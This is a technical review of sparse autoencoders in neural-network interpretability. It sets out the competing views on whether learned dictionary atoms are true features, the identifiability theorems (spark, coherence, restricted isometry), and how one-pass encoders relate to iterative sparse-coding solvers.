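People who train SAEs agree on the algebra but disagree about what the decoder's learned columns are. Some think they are the network's own building blocks, or at least some of them. Others think the network has such building blocks but SAEs are bad at finding them. A third view is that the columns mostly reflect the training objective. A fourth is that the columns can be useful for research whichever of these views is right.

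### True atoms, the common ones first

Bricken and colleagues noticed that larger dictionaries tend to replace one broad atom with a cluster of narrower ones pointing in similar directions, which they called feature splitting. They conjectured that there is an idealised set of features, which dictionary learning would return if the dictionary's size were unlimited. On this view, a smaller dictionary lacks room for the whole set, so it represents those features with broader atoms. They explained the clusters by arguing that features with similar effects on the output need similar activations. For example, features that fire on full stops in different kinds of text all predict a space and a capital letter next.

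If this is right, the exact size of the dictionary matters less, because a small dictionary is a coarse summary of a large one. But they allowed that it could be wrong. If the network represents a property along a curve or a surface, there may be no unique finite list of directions to find, and splitting could go on indefinitely.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every activation vector is a weighted sum of at most K atoms from one fixed list, and that the atoms are distinct enough for the vector to determine the weights. They prove that if the data are also varied enough, no other equally economical list fits. Their "recovery principle" is that an SAE too small to hold the whole list still finds the most frequent atoms, provided its sparsity is set appropriately, and that a larger one also finds some rarer atoms.

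Peng, Kleinberg and Garg explain the principle by analogy with vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every morning might coin the word "sidewalktree", which saves a word each day. But describing a tree standing alone would then take two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", instead of just "tree". If the situations vary enough, a limited vocabulary allows shorter descriptions when it contains "tree" and "sidewalk" instead. They suggest that a similar pressure may explain why essentially all languages have words for river, sky and red.

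Splitting looks awkward for this theory, because a broad atom in a small SAE can vanish from a larger one. Their answer is that many learned columns are "molecules", mixtures of several true atoms. Suppose the true atoms are "pet", "dog" and "cat", and "pet" is active whenever either of the others is. What an SAE learns then depends on how many columns it can spare for the family:

| Columns available | What they become | Does one fire on every pet? |
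|---|---|---|
| 1 | "pet" with a little "dog" and "cat" mixed in | Yes |
| 2 | "pet" + "dog", and "pet" + "cat" | No |
| 3 | "pet", "dog" and "cat" | Yes |

So the general atom should disappear at middling dictionary sizes and come back at larger ones, contrary to the view that bigger dictionaries only get more specific. The theory also predicts that many atoms of a small SAE will reappear in every larger one, and that SAEs trained on different texts will share the atoms that are common in both.

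Peng, Kleinberg and Garg acknowledge several limits to their results. Their uniqueness proof doesn't show that atoms exist, and they remark that a conclusion this strong could be taken as evidence against the assumption behind it. Two features that always occur together cannot be separated, and too tight a limit on active atoms can cause splitting even in a large dictionary. As the dictionary grows, the recovery principle guarantees a smaller share of its atoms, although their simulations did better than the guarantee. They tested the predictions only on two models that turn a piece of text into a single vector, leaving the internal layers of language models for later work.

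### The right target, missed

The second view is that a sparse dictionary is the right thing to look for, but the standard SAE is a poor way to estimate it. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* separates the question of whether a vector has a unique sparse code when the dictionary is known from the question of whether the data determine the dictionary. In classical theory, both are true under suitable conditions, but these results describe the best solution, so they help only if the training algorithm reaches it.

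The paper's main argument is by elimination, using artificial data with a known dictionary. A solver that has the true dictionary finds the right codes almost perfectly, even for combinations of features that were missing from the training data, so the problem is solvable. The same solver falls well short when it uses the SAE's dictionary instead. The SAE's columns must therefore point in the wrong directions, and computing the codes more carefully can't correct that.

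Researchers in this camp don't quite agree on where the fault begins. O'Neill and colleagues showed in 2024 that replacing the encoder with a solver improves the codes even when the dictionary stays the same, so the encoder is partly at fault. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) connect the encoder's errors to errors in the dictionary. During training, the codes determine how each column changes, so an encoder that misjudges the codes may also push the columns in wrong directions. They therefore drop the encoder and run a solver throughout training. After the solver has picked the active atoms, they refit the weights without the L1 penalty to undo its shrinkage. They also penalise pairs of atoms that fire together and point in nearly the same direction, because otherwise several columns can converge on one feature.

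The last two steps matter because a solver alone is not enough. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* reports that classical dictionary learning, which also uses a solver, beats SAEs on small problems but fails as they do when there are many features to find. Choi and colleagues report that their version keeps working on larger artificial problems. But they found that how well ordinary SAEs do depends on the size of the true dictionary and how unevenly its atoms occur, and they acknowledge that nobody knows which setting resembles a real model. The second view therefore has strong evidence that SAEs *can* miss a true dictionary, but weaker evidence that they do so in practice.

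### Built into the objective and the encoder

The third view starts from Dorrell's argument that dictionary learning with an L1 penalty splits hierarchies of features whatever the network does. At an optimum, no atom fires only while some other atom is active, so a "digits in base64" atom can't exist alongside a "base64" atom that is active whenever it fires. Bricken and colleagues found one general base64 atom in a smaller dictionary and three in a larger one, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. If Dorrell is right, this split is hardly evidence for or against the network having a general notion of base64.

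*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler example of the same pressure, in which a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six atoms can describe any coloured shape, two at a time. With nine atoms, an SAE can give each combination its own column and use only one at a time. If the "blue" and "square" directions are perpendicular and both have weight 1, the two-atom code has an L1 of 2, while a single "blue square" atom of length 1 rebuilds the same vector with a weight of √2 (about 1.4). The merged atom therefore gives a lower L0 and a lower L1, even though the network represents blue and square separately.

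With unlimited columns, the L1 penalty is lowest when the dictionary has an atom for every direction in which a data point lies. For atoms of length 1, the triangle inequality means that the weights in a code add up to at least the length of the vector they rebuild, and the two are equal only if every active atom points in the same direction as the vector. Dorrell derives the same limit. This counts against the conjecture of Bricken and colleagues in its original form, because with an unlimited dictionary their L1 objective would favour something close to a list of the data.

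Peng, Kleinberg and Garg avoid this limit because they study a different problem. They cap the number of active atoms instead of penalising L1, so merging "pet" with "dog" has no benefit if the cap allows both to be active. They also assume that the strengths of active atoms vary freely, so no single "blue square" column can match both a strong blue with a faint square and a faint blue with a strong square. Their recovery principle covers only dictionaries with fewer columns than true atoms. Both sets of results can be correct, but they imply different remedies for Anthropic's large SAEs, which use a penalty. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg suspect that this penalty is too high, but the straight-line argument applies to any penalty above zero if the dictionary is wide enough.

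*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) finds further assumptions in the encoder. To represent one concept cleanly, an atom has to fire in the region of activation space that the concept occupies, and the architecture limits what shape that region can have. A ReLU atom fires on one side of a flat boundary, so if a network places "small", "medium" and "large" in order along a line, any ReLU atom that fires on "medium" also fires on "small" or "large". TopK atoms compete with each other, so their regions can be more flexible, but using a fixed k implicitly means assuming that every concept needs the same number of dimensions. Changing the architecture may therefore reveal some concepts and hide others, even if the reconstruction error stays similar.

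None of these authors claims that atoms are pure artefacts. Dorrell finds that dictionary learning extracts features stably if the features are sparse and independent of each other. Hindupur and colleagues hold that an SAE can recover concepts if its assumptions match how those concepts are laid out. They designed an SAE for particular layouts, but they acknowledge that the true layout in real models isn't fully known. Leask and colleagues conclude that SAEs don't find "canonical" units, which they define as unique, complete and impossible to break into smaller parts, partly because their "Einstein" atom broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They are unsure whether canonical units exist at all.

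The blue-square argument also has a gap, which Bricken and colleagues had discussed earlier. They found hundreds of atoms for the word "the" in particular contexts, such as "the" in physics. They accepted that the L1 penalty might be producing these, but thought the network probably did use such combinations to some extent. If "the" and "physics" were separate directions, the model could only add together its predictions for what tends to follow "the" and what tends to occur in physics. A direction for the combination allows sharper predictions. Since training would favour a merged atom anyway, finding one is only weak evidence that the network has such a unit, but the network may still have it.

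### Hypotheses, whoever owns the atoms

By early 2025 SAEs had done badly in two large evaluations. Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers to detect given concepts, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and found that classifiers using SAE codes did no better than those using the original activation vectors. Wu and colleagues found that simple baselines beat SAEs at detection, and that prompting or fine-tuning a model steered it better than amplifying an atom did. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAEs lower priority.

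Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, pointed out that in all these tasks the researcher names the concept beforehand. They didn't find the results surprising. A code that only approximately rebuilds a vector holds less information about the input than the vector does, so it is a worse starting point for a classifier. As for steering, developers have already trained language models to follow instructions such as "mention the Golden Gate Bridge".

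Unlike most of these baselines, SAEs provide a list of candidates that nobody had to specify. Suppose a researcher wants to know what makes people click on a headline. They can train an SAE on vectors that represent headlines and look for atoms whose weights predict clicks. They then show a language model some headlines with high weights on one of these atoms and some with low weights, and ask what the high-weight headlines have in common. To check the description, they have a language model label more headlines for that concept and compare the labels with the atom's weights.

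Peng, Movva and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have named it in advance as the answer, even if it is a familiar idea such as surprise. Their second example is studying what a language model represents while it works, for instance after it has written the first line of a poem. They also suggest using SAEs to look for concepts that bias a model's outputs or predict patients' health.

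They don't claim that SAEs are useless for known concepts, and they cite a growing number of positive results there. Their distinction is about comparative advantage, and it explains the pattern of successes and failures rather well. How much the dispute over true atoms still matters depends on the question. The headline hypothesis can be tested by checking whether surprising headlines get more clicks in fresh data. The atom only suggested the hypothesis, so it needn't be anything that the underlying model uses. With a poor dictionary, the researcher misses some ideas that a better one would have suggested, but the dictionary can't make a false hypothesis pass a fair test. The answer about the poem, however, is a claim about the language model itself, so an atom that the model doesn't use would give a wrong answer, however sensible its label.

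### Which views go together

Some researchers hold more than one of these views. Kenny Peng, Jon Kleinberg and Nikhil Garg co-wrote both the atomic theory and the paper on unknown concepts. The two positions are compatible, since a tool can be useful now and also improve as it grows. Leask and colleagues argue that no size of SAE gives canonical units, but they also come close to the fourth view, because they recommend trying several sizes and keeping whichever suits the task. Three of the researchers who wrote *Projecting Assumptions* also worked on *From Flat to Hierarchical*, whose matching pursuit encoder is the kind of repair needed if the second view is right.

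The second view shares the first view's premise that true features exist, since an estimator can be poor only if there is something to estimate. The two views differ on what to do next. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg expect ordinary SAEs to keep improving with size if their sparsity is right, while *Stop Probing, Start Coding* treats learning large dictionaries as an open problem. Someone who holds the third view can also accept that true features exist, and doubt only that the sparsest dictionary contains them.

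### Three things that "recovery" can mean

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "recovery", which covers three different achievements.

| What the SAE gets right | How to check | Where the check is possible |
|---|---|---|
| The same atoms on every training run | Train twice and match the atoms | Any data |
| The directions that generated the data | Compare with the known dictionary | Artificial data |
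| The variables the network computes with | Change an atom's weight and watch the output | Any network one can run and alter |

Agreement between runs is the easiest to measure, and it is necessary but not sufficient for the second kind of recovery. Two runs that both find the whole true dictionary must agree, so if they disagree, at least one has missed something. But runs can agree and still be wrong. Principal component analysis normally gives the same directions on the same data, up to sign, but those directions are always perpendicular, so they can't match true features that overlap. In Choi and colleagues' tests on artificial data, methods whose runs agreed more also came closer to the true dictionary. Agreement is therefore a reasonable hint of recovery on real models, where we can't compare the result with the true dictionary, if real activations are similar enough to the artificial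 ones.

If "dog" never occurs without "pet", one can subtract some of the "pet" direction from the "dog" atom and raise the weight on "pet" to compensate, without changing the sum or which atoms fire on each input. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg accept this ambiguity, and for hierarchies they claim to recover only *when* an atom fires. That is enough for labelling atoms, but someone steering with the "dog" column would also want to know how much "pet" it contains.

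The second and third kinds do not always coincide. An activation vector may contain a direction that no later part of the network uses, and Bricken and colleagues worried that strong solvers would find such directions. The near-perfect solver of the second view could therefore list things that are in the data but play no part in the computation. Conversely, a network might receive "the" and "physics" as separate ingredients and then compute with their combination.

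Bricken and colleagues checked whether the model uses an atom by looking at the atom's effect on the model's output. SAE training uses only the activation vectors, not what the model does with them. So if an atom fires on Arabic script and also makes Arabic script more likely, the second fact is independent evidence that the model uses that direction. This is good evidence of use, but it can't show whether the atom is a basic unit. Adding a "blue square" column to an activation vector also adds blue and square, so the output would change in the expected way even if the network had only the separate features.

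### The questions that divide them

- *Do sparse data determine one dictionary?* The first two views need them to, at least approximately. If very different dictionaries explained the same vectors equally well and equally sparsely, there would be nothing for a bigger SAE or a better solver to converge on.
- *Does training find it?* A theorem about the best solution says little about where gradient descent stops, or about what a one-pass encoder can compute. This is where the first view and the second part company.
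- *Is the sparsest dictionary the true one?* If merged atoms such as "blue square" are cheaper than the features they combine, a perfect optimiser would move away from those features, and the solvers of the second view would make matters worse.
- *What do real models show?* Nobody can look up the true dictionary of a language model. How much do its SAEs agree with each other, do broad atoms come back as dictionaries grow, and would a dictionary of random directions have done nearly as well?

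## When sparse data fix the dictionary uniquely

Whether sparse data determine a unique dictionary depends on whether each activation vector has only one sparse code when the dictionary is known. If a vector can have several, we couldn't tell which features are active even if we knew the true dictionary.

### Unique codes in a known dictionary

The *spark* of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of atoms. A set is linearly dependent if some weighted sum of its atoms equals zero with weights that are not all zero. In the earlier example with atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), any two atoms are independent but all three are dependent, so the spark is 3.

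If the dictionary's spark exceeds 2k, a vector has at most one code with k or fewer non-zero weights. Suppose two such codes, z and z′, rebuild the same vector, so that Dz = Dz′. Then D(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero weights. Since no 2k atoms are linearly dependent, z − z′ must be zero, so the two codes are the same.

The converse also holds. If some 2k atoms are linearly dependent, a weighted sum of them equals zero with weights that are not all zero. Moving half the terms to the other side of the equation gives two different codes for the same vector, each with at most k atoms. This may not work with non-negative codes, because the terms to move are those with negative weights, which may not be half of them. In the three-atom dictionary, codes with one atom are unique but codes with two are not, which is why (1.2, 1.6) had both (1.2, 1.6, 0) and (0, 0, 2) as codes.

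In d dimensions any d + 1 vectors are dependent, so the spark can guarantee uniqueness for at most d/2 active atoms. Random atoms reach this limit with probability 1. In 4,096 dimensions that would allow 2,048 active atoms, far more than SAEs typically use. But nobody can verify the spark of a large trained dictionary. Computing it is NP-hard, as Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) note in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*. With 4,096 atoms and 40 active, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 atoms to test. A set of atoms that is almost dependent also passes the test, even though a tiny reconstruction error could turn one code into a very different one.

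*Coherence*, the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different atoms, is much easier to compute, and it puts a floor under the spark. Take s atoms of length 1 whose weighted sum is zero, and let c be the weight that is largest in absolute value. Now take the dot product of the whole sum with that weight's atom. The atom itself contributes c, and the other s − 1 atoms contribute at most (s − 1)μ|c| between them, where μ is the coherence. The total can be zero only if (s − 1)μ is at least 1. So every dependent set has at least 1 + 1/μ atoms, and codes are unique whenever

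k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

Consider 65,536 atoms in 4,096 dimensions. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 1/64, or 0.016, in absolute value. But there are over two billion pairs, and the most similar pair will have a cosine near 0.10. The right-hand side is then about 5.5, which guarantees unique codes for up to 5 active atoms. A more careful arrangement of the atoms would help, up to a point. For m atoms in d dimensions, the Welch bound puts the coherence at no less than

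√((m − d) / (d(m − 1)))

which is about 0.015 here. Even a dictionary that reached this floor would have a guarantee for only 33 active atoms.

Trained dictionaries are likely to do worse, because coherence depends only on the most similar pair of atoms. In a dictionary of 65,536 atoms, one pair with a cosine of 0.9 reduces the guarantee to a single active atom, however well spread the other atoms are. SAEs do contain close neighbours, such as the base64 atoms of Bricken and colleagues. SAEs also commonly have dozens of active atoms per input, so the coherence bound is correct but nearly useless for them.

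### Restricted isometry

The restricted isometry property deals with whole groups of atoms and tolerates error. A dictionary has it at order s, with constant δ, if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z with at most s non-zeros. If δ is below 1 at order 2k, no non-zero code with 2k atoms can vanish, and the subtraction argument again makes codes with k atoms unique.

It also limits how much reconstruction errors can change the code. Suppose two codes z and z′, each using k atoms, both rebuild the same vector to within a distance ε. Then D(z − z′) has length at most 2ε, so the codes differ by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ). In the three-atom dictionary, the closest pair has a cosine of 0.8, so δ is 0.8 at order 2. Two one-atom codes that each rebuild the vector to within 0.1 can then differ by at most about 0.45. A smaller δ would tighten this bound.

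Checking this property exactly is as hopeless as computing the spark, but random dictionaries have it with high probability once the number of dimensions is at least about

C · k · ln(m/k)

for some constant C. With a small enough δ, basis pursuit (the L1 method of Chen and colleagues) also finds the unique code, so the code is computable as well as unique.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* works this out for a million features with 100 active at once. The logarithm of 10,000 is about 9.2, so the formula gives about 920 dimensions if C is 1. In the paper's own simulations, however, a solver that had been handed the true dictionary only reached near-perfect recovery at a C of about 2. That doubles the requirement to about 1,840, still well within the 4,096 dimensions of a typical language model. (The simulations had 50 to 200 features with 3 to 10 active, so a million features is a long extrapolation.)

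Applied to the dictionary of 65,536 atoms in 4,096 dimensions, these conditions give very different limits:

| Condition | Active atoms allowed |
|---|---|
| Coherence, random atoms | 5 |
| Coherence, best conceivable arrangement | 33 |
| Dimension formula with C = 2, random atoms | about 400 |
| Spark, random atoms, no error at all | 2,048 |

The figure of 400 is the most relevant to practice, but only if a trained dictionary's atoms are spread out roughly like random ones. Features with related meanings may well have related directions, and a formula for random atoms doesn't cover that case.

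### Why linear read-out needs more room

These limits assume a method that works out the whole code jointly. A linear read-out instead takes the dot product of the activation vector with one fixed vector per feature, and each result must match that feature's strength to within some error ε. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that a linear read-out needs many more dimensions.

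The cause is cross-talk, which in the worst case has the same sign from every active feature. To keep the total below ε with k features active, each feature's overlap with another's read-out vector must be no larger than about ε/k. The largest overlaps among m random directions in d dimensions are of the order of √(ln m / d), so it is enough for d to grow as k² ln m. Garg and colleagues prove that no cleverer choice of vectors does much better, since d must grow at least as fast as

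(k² / log k) · log(m/k)

The proof starts from a known theorem that, with too few dimensions, any large enough group of features contains a pair that interfere. Applying this to every large group shows that many such pairs exist. Some feature must then have at least 2k others interfering with its read-out, and at least k of those push it in the same direction. An input with k of these features active makes the read-out wrong by more than ε.

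For a million features with 100 active, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* estimates that a linear read-out needs about 20,000 dimensions, compared with 920 for the best non-linear method. Both figures were calculated with unknown constants set to 1, so their ratio is only a rough guide. The growth rates are more reliable. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the dimensions needed by a solver and nearly quadruples those needed by a linear read-out. Garg and colleagues also show that adding a bias and an activation function to the read-out changes little, which matters for SAEs because their encoders have nearly this form.

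### From unique codes to a unique dictionary

When the dictionary is unknown, another dictionary with completely different atoms might explain the same data. The data can rule this out because of how sparse sums of atoms are arranged in space.

Suppose every vector is a combination of two atoms. Those that combine "French" and "dog" lie in the plane spanned by those two directions, while those that combine "French" and "question" lie in another plane. With enough data we can find the planes, since three points and the origin almost never lie in one plane by chance. The two planes meet in a line, which is the direction of "French". Repeating this with other pairs of planes gives the other atoms.

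The argument needs the same spark condition as before. In three dimensions, the "French"/"dog" plane also meets a "question"/"legal" plane in a line, although the planes share no atom, and that line doesn't correspond to a feature. If every four atoms are linearly independent, which requires at least four dimensions, planes that share no atom meet only at the origin.

Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein made this kind of argument into a theorem in 2006, the year they published K-SVD. Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer (2015) proved a version for randomly drawn codes. They showed that any dictionary of the right size that rebuilds all the data with codes of the right sparsity must be the original one, up to order and scale. Charles Garfinkle and Hillar (2019) then allowed for noise, with the error in the recovered atoms proportional to the noise. Rémi Gribonval and Karin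 Schnass (2010) asked a different question, namely whether the true dictionary is a *local* optimum of the L1 objective, one that small changes can't improve. The assumptions differ a good deal:

| Result | Sparsity and atoms | Variety of codes | Dictionary size | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein | k atoms per code, spark above 2k | At least k + 1 examples on every possible support, with no accidental alignments | Known | None |
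| Hillar and Sommer | At most k atoms per code, spark above 2k | Enough random examples on every possible support | Known | None |
| Garfinkle and Hillar | At most k atoms per code, with a partial result if the spark condition fails | Many examples each on a smaller set of supports that separates every atom from the rest | An upper limit is enough | Small and bounded |
| Gribonval and Schnass | Each atom active at random, with a random weight, and atoms close to perpendicular | A number of examples proportional to m log m | Equal to the number of dimensions | None |

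An SAE's training data can't include examples on every possible support. With 4,096 atoms and 40 active, there are about 3 × 10⁹⁶ supports, but Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs of that size on 512 million activation vectors. Garfinkle and Hillar's result requires far fewer supports, because a few supports that share only one atom are enough to separate that atom from the others. Gribonval and Schnass's result requires few examples in total, but it applies to dictionaries that are not overcomplete. Gribonval later extended it with Rodolphe Jenatton and Francis Bach to overcomplete dictionaries, allowing for noise and outliers in the data.

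A proof that the true dictionary is a local optimum is more relevant to training than a uniqueness theorem, because gradient descent that starts nearby could converge to it. But gradient descent may start far away, and there may be other local optima.

### Features that always occur together

Without varied supports, sparse data may not reveal a model's features. Suppose a model represents "thunder" in the direction (1, 0) and "lightning" in the direction (0, 1), and every text that mentions one mentions the other. If the two always have the same strength, the data contain only multiples of (1, 1), and a single atom in that direction describes them best.

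Letting the strengths vary doesn't solve the problem. Take an input with thunder at 1 and lightning at 2, so that the activation vector is (1, 2). Now keep the "thunder" atom and replace the "lightning" atom with (−0.6, 0.8). The new code is 2.5 of each atom, since the first coordinate is 2.5 − 1.5 = 1 and the second is 2.5 × 0.8 = 2. For every input on which both features are active, the new dictionary also gives an exact reconstruction from two atoms with non-negative weights, so the two dictionaries have the same reconstruction error and L0 on these inputs.

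An L1 penalty selects one of these dictionaries, but not necessarily the right one. The original code has an L1 norm of 3 and the new one has an L1 norm of 5, so the penalty rules out the new dictionary here. In general, the penalty is lowest for the pair of atoms that most tightly encloses the data. If neither feature is ever less than half as strong as the other, the tightest pair points along (2, 1) and (1, 2), which are both mixtures of the two features. If some texts mentioned only thunder, they would fix its direction, because their vectors would all lie along (1, 0).

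Wang and colleagues propose an SAE that learns its atoms in order of frequency, and state a theorem that its best solution is exactly the true dictionary. The theorem assumes sparse non-negative codes and a dictionary whose spark is more than twice the sparsity, but not that the codes have varied supports. It can't be right as stated, because a data set with only one vector could meet these assumptions and leave most of the atoms undetermined. The theorem also needs one of the classical conditions.

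### The theorems of the atomic theory

The classical theorems compare dictionaries of the same fixed size and sparsity. For SAEs nobody knows the true value of either, so Peng and colleagues let both vary in their atomic theory. Every activation vector is still a sum of at most K atoms from a list of M, but the sum is exact and the weights are non-negative. To ensure the atoms are distinct enough, they require the lower bound of the restricted isometry property for codes with 2K atoms, which prevents different codes from producing the same activation vector.

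Their condition on variety, *richness*, requires that for every set of K atoms, the codes with exactly those atoms active do not all fit inside a finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces. Features whose strengths vary freely meet this condition, but features that are only on or off do not.

Theorem 1 then compares the true dictionary with any rival that also describes all the vectors exactly and also has the lower isometry property:

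- If the rival has the same number of atoms and the same limit on active atoms, it is the same dictionary in a different order.
- A rival with a lower limit on active atoms can't exist, whatever its size.
- A rival with fewer atoms must sometimes use at least 2K of them at once.

Richness almost directly rules out a sparsity limit below K. A rival dictionary with finitely many atoms, using at most K − 1 at a time, can only represent points in a finite collection of subspaces, each with K − 1 dimensions or fewer. Richness means that the data don't fit inside any such collection.

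The proof that a smaller rival needs 2K active atoms is longer. Peng and colleagues show that the rival can rebuild each true atom from a few of its own, and they link each true atom to the rival atoms that rebuild it. Any group of up to 2K true atoms is linearly independent, so rebuilding it takes at least as many rival atoms as the group contains. If the rival always uses fewer than 2K atoms at once, the same bound holds for groups of any size. By Hall's marriage theorem, a standard result on matching, every true atom can then be paired with a different rival atom, so the rival can't have fewer atoms.

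Requiring an exact description of every input is demanding, and an SAE probably has far fewer than M atoms. The *recovery principle*, Theorem 2, drops the requirements on exactness and size but adds others. Every input must have exactly K active atoms, and no strength or combination of strengths can be too rare or too common. For every pair of atoms, each must be active without the other at least a fixed share of the time, which rules out pairs like thunder and lightning. The learned dictionary must have m atoms, use the correct K, have the lower isometry property, and reach a reconstruction error within a constant factor of the best possible for its size.

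Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all atoms rarer than the m-th most common. The learned dictionary then recovers atom i, both its direction and the inputs on which it fires, as closely as one likes if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C depends on the closeness one asks for but not on m or M.

The proof has the same geometric core as the classical ones. If a dictionary accurately reconstructs the vectors with a given support, some set of its own atoms must span nearly the same subspace, and intersecting several such subspaces isolates single atoms. This is hard to show because neighbouring vectors might use different sets of learned atoms, and the number of possible sets is huge. The isometry property limits how much the best set can change between nearby vectors, so Peng and colleagues can find a region of the subspace where one set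 suffices. Finally, a dictionary that failed to recover the common atoms would have a higher loss than one that ignored the rare atoms, so a near-optimal dictionary must recover the common ones.

How much this guarantees depends heavily on how fast the frequencies fall. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to i^(−α), with α above 1, the theorem guarantees a number of atoms proportional to m^(1 − 1/α). With α = 2 and 65,536 learned atoms, that is 256 times an unknown constant, and quadrupling the dictionary doubles the number. With α = 1.2 it is about 6 times an unknown constant. If frequencies fall only as one over the rank, the guaranteed number hardly grows at all until m approaches M. The theorem therefore makes it plausible that small SAEs find some true features, but it can't say how many a particular SAE has found. (A further theorem covers features that imply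 one another, which raise problems of their own.)

Peng and colleagues used AI to prove the final versions of these theorems and published formal proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. These proofs are good reason to trust the deductions, but they can't establish that activation vectors meet the assumptions.

### A stable dictionary with undetermined codes

Nelson and colleagues call an SAE nearly identifiable if any two trainings on unlimited data would give both almost the same atoms and almost the same codes, apart from order and sign. This definition doesn't mention true features. Their impossibility theorem shows that agreement on the atoms is not enough.

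The dictionary constructed for the theorem has all its atoms in one k-dimensional subspace. For k = 2, the atoms could be (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The vector (1, 1) can then be coded with weight 1 on each of the first two atoms or about 0.75 on each of the last two. Any continuous encoder that uses this dictionary has an equally accurate and equally sparse alternative that activates different atoms on some inputs. Two training runs could therefore learn identical dictionaries but differ in which atoms are active for the same input.

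This is an existence result about an extreme case, and Nelson and colleagues describe it as well known in sparse coding. A dictionary confined to k dimensions can reconstruct only data that lie close to a k-dimensional subspace, and nobody trains an SAE on such data. But the same ambiguity can arise on a smaller scale wherever a trained dictionary has a cluster of nearly dependent atoms that the encoder could exchange for one another.

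Their positive result requires restricted isometry only where it matters. Instead of all sets of 2k atoms, they consider the union of the supports of any two codes that the SAE actually produces. They prove that two SAEs which meet this condition have nearly the same atoms and codes, provided that:

- every atom is the only one shared by some pair of supports, and any two atoms also occur in supports that have no atom in common;
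- the codes on each support vary enough to fill out some region with positive volume;
- the data are bounded, and each code has the best possible weights for its support;
- the reconstruction error is small on almost every input.

The proof again matches subspaces and then intersects them. If both SAEs reconstruct the same varied inputs accurately, the atoms in a support of one must span nearly the same subspace as the atoms in some support of the other. Two supports that share only one atom must then correspond to two that also share only one, which pairs each shared atom in one SAE with an atom in the other.

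Nelson and colleagues had to repair this theorem after the conference had accepted their paper, because they found while formalising it in Lean that their original condition on varied codes was too weak. They had required varied codes among inputs that share a support in one SAE, but the proof requires them among inputs that share a support in both. They fixed this by requiring the codes to fill a region with positive volume. They argue that real encoders would violate this condition only in unusual cases, such as when the data vary in fewer than k directions where k atoms are active.

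### Which assumptions one can check

Some of these conditions concern the true features and cannot be checked in a language model, because nobody can observe how many true features are active on an input or whether two of them always occur together. But the theorems compare a reference dictionary with other dictionaries, and one can use the *learned* dictionary as the reference. If it met the conditions, any other dictionary of the same size and sparsity that fitted the data as well would have to match it closely. That would include the true dictionary, if one exists and is no larger and no less sparse. Garfinkle and Hillar suggest using their theorem this way to certify a proposed solution.

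One can measure several of the conditions for a learned dictionary. Computing coherence takes one pass over the pairs of atoms. One can also count how often one atom in a pair fires without the other, and how many different supports (sets of active atoms) separate each atom from the rest, although a sample may miss rare combinations.

Restricted isometry on observed supports is only partly measurable. For a set of atoms, Nelson and colleagues compute the sum of each atom's squared cosines with the others, then average over the set. They apply this to the 80 atoms that respond most strongly to an input, twice as many as the SAE keeps. Their standard TopK SAE on the language model Pythia-160M scored 0.183, and training with signed codes and a penalty on this quantity lowered the score to 0.114. Random atoms in the same 768 dimensions would score about 0.10, so the penalised dictionary is about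 as well spread as a random one by this measure. However, a low average does not guarantee restricted isometry. A set of 80 atoms that are all perpendicular except for two identical ones scores only 0.025, yet the division of weight between the identical atoms is completely undetermined.

The condition on reconstruction error is easy to check, and real SAEs fail it badly. With 40 active atoms and activation vectors of length 1, the theorem of Nelson and colleagues requires an error below about 0.007 on almost every input, even with every other constant at its most favourable value. Their SAEs on Pythia-160M have a typical error of about 0.4, so the theorem does not establish whether another dictionary would do as well. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and their best SAE on artificial data gave nearly identical dictionaries from run to run with a typical error of about 0.03.

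The recovery principle holds even when errors are large, as long as they are within a constant factor of the best possible. For real activations nobody knows the best possible error, so an SAE with a lower error than other SAEs may still be far from it. Its encoder might be unable to compute the best codes, or gradient descent might have stopped at a poor dictionary. If either puts the error outside that factor, a theorem about near-best solutions does not apply.

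## What a one-pass encoder can and cannot compute

The limits of an SAE's encoder are easiest to see beside the solver that it abbreviates.

### One step of a solver

Iterative soft thresholding, or ISTA, finds a sparse code when the dictionary D is fixed. Halving the earlier loss and writing θ for λ/2 keeps the constants tidy without changing the best code, so the solver minimises

½‖x − Dz‖² + θ‖z‖₁

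over non-negative codes z. It starts with every weight at zero and repeats three operations:

1. Compute the residual, x − Dz.
2. Take the dot product of the residual with every atom, and add η times the result to that atom's weight.
3. Subtract ηθ from every weight, and set anything negative to zero.

In one line, z becomes

ReLU(z + ηDᵀ(x − Dz) − ηθ)

(For signed codes, the last operation moves each weight, whether positive or negative, towards zero by ηθ. This is the "soft thresholding" in the algorithm's name.) The loss falls at every step if the step size η is at most one over the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD.

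At the first step z is zero, so the formula reduces to ReLU(ηDᵀx − ηθ). This is the one-step encoder that Zhu and colleagues derived. Its weights are the transposed dictionary, and every unit has a negative bias.

With the same atoms as before, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the input (1.2, 1.6) is twice the third atom. Its dot products with the three atoms are 1.2, 1.6 and 2. A one-step encoder with a step size of 1 needs a threshold of at least 1.6 to set the first two weights to zero, which leaves the third weight at 0.4 or less instead of 2. Scaling up the weights afterwards doesn't help much, because at the same threshold the input (0.6, 0.8), which is half as large, has a largest dot product of only 1, so all of its weights are zero.

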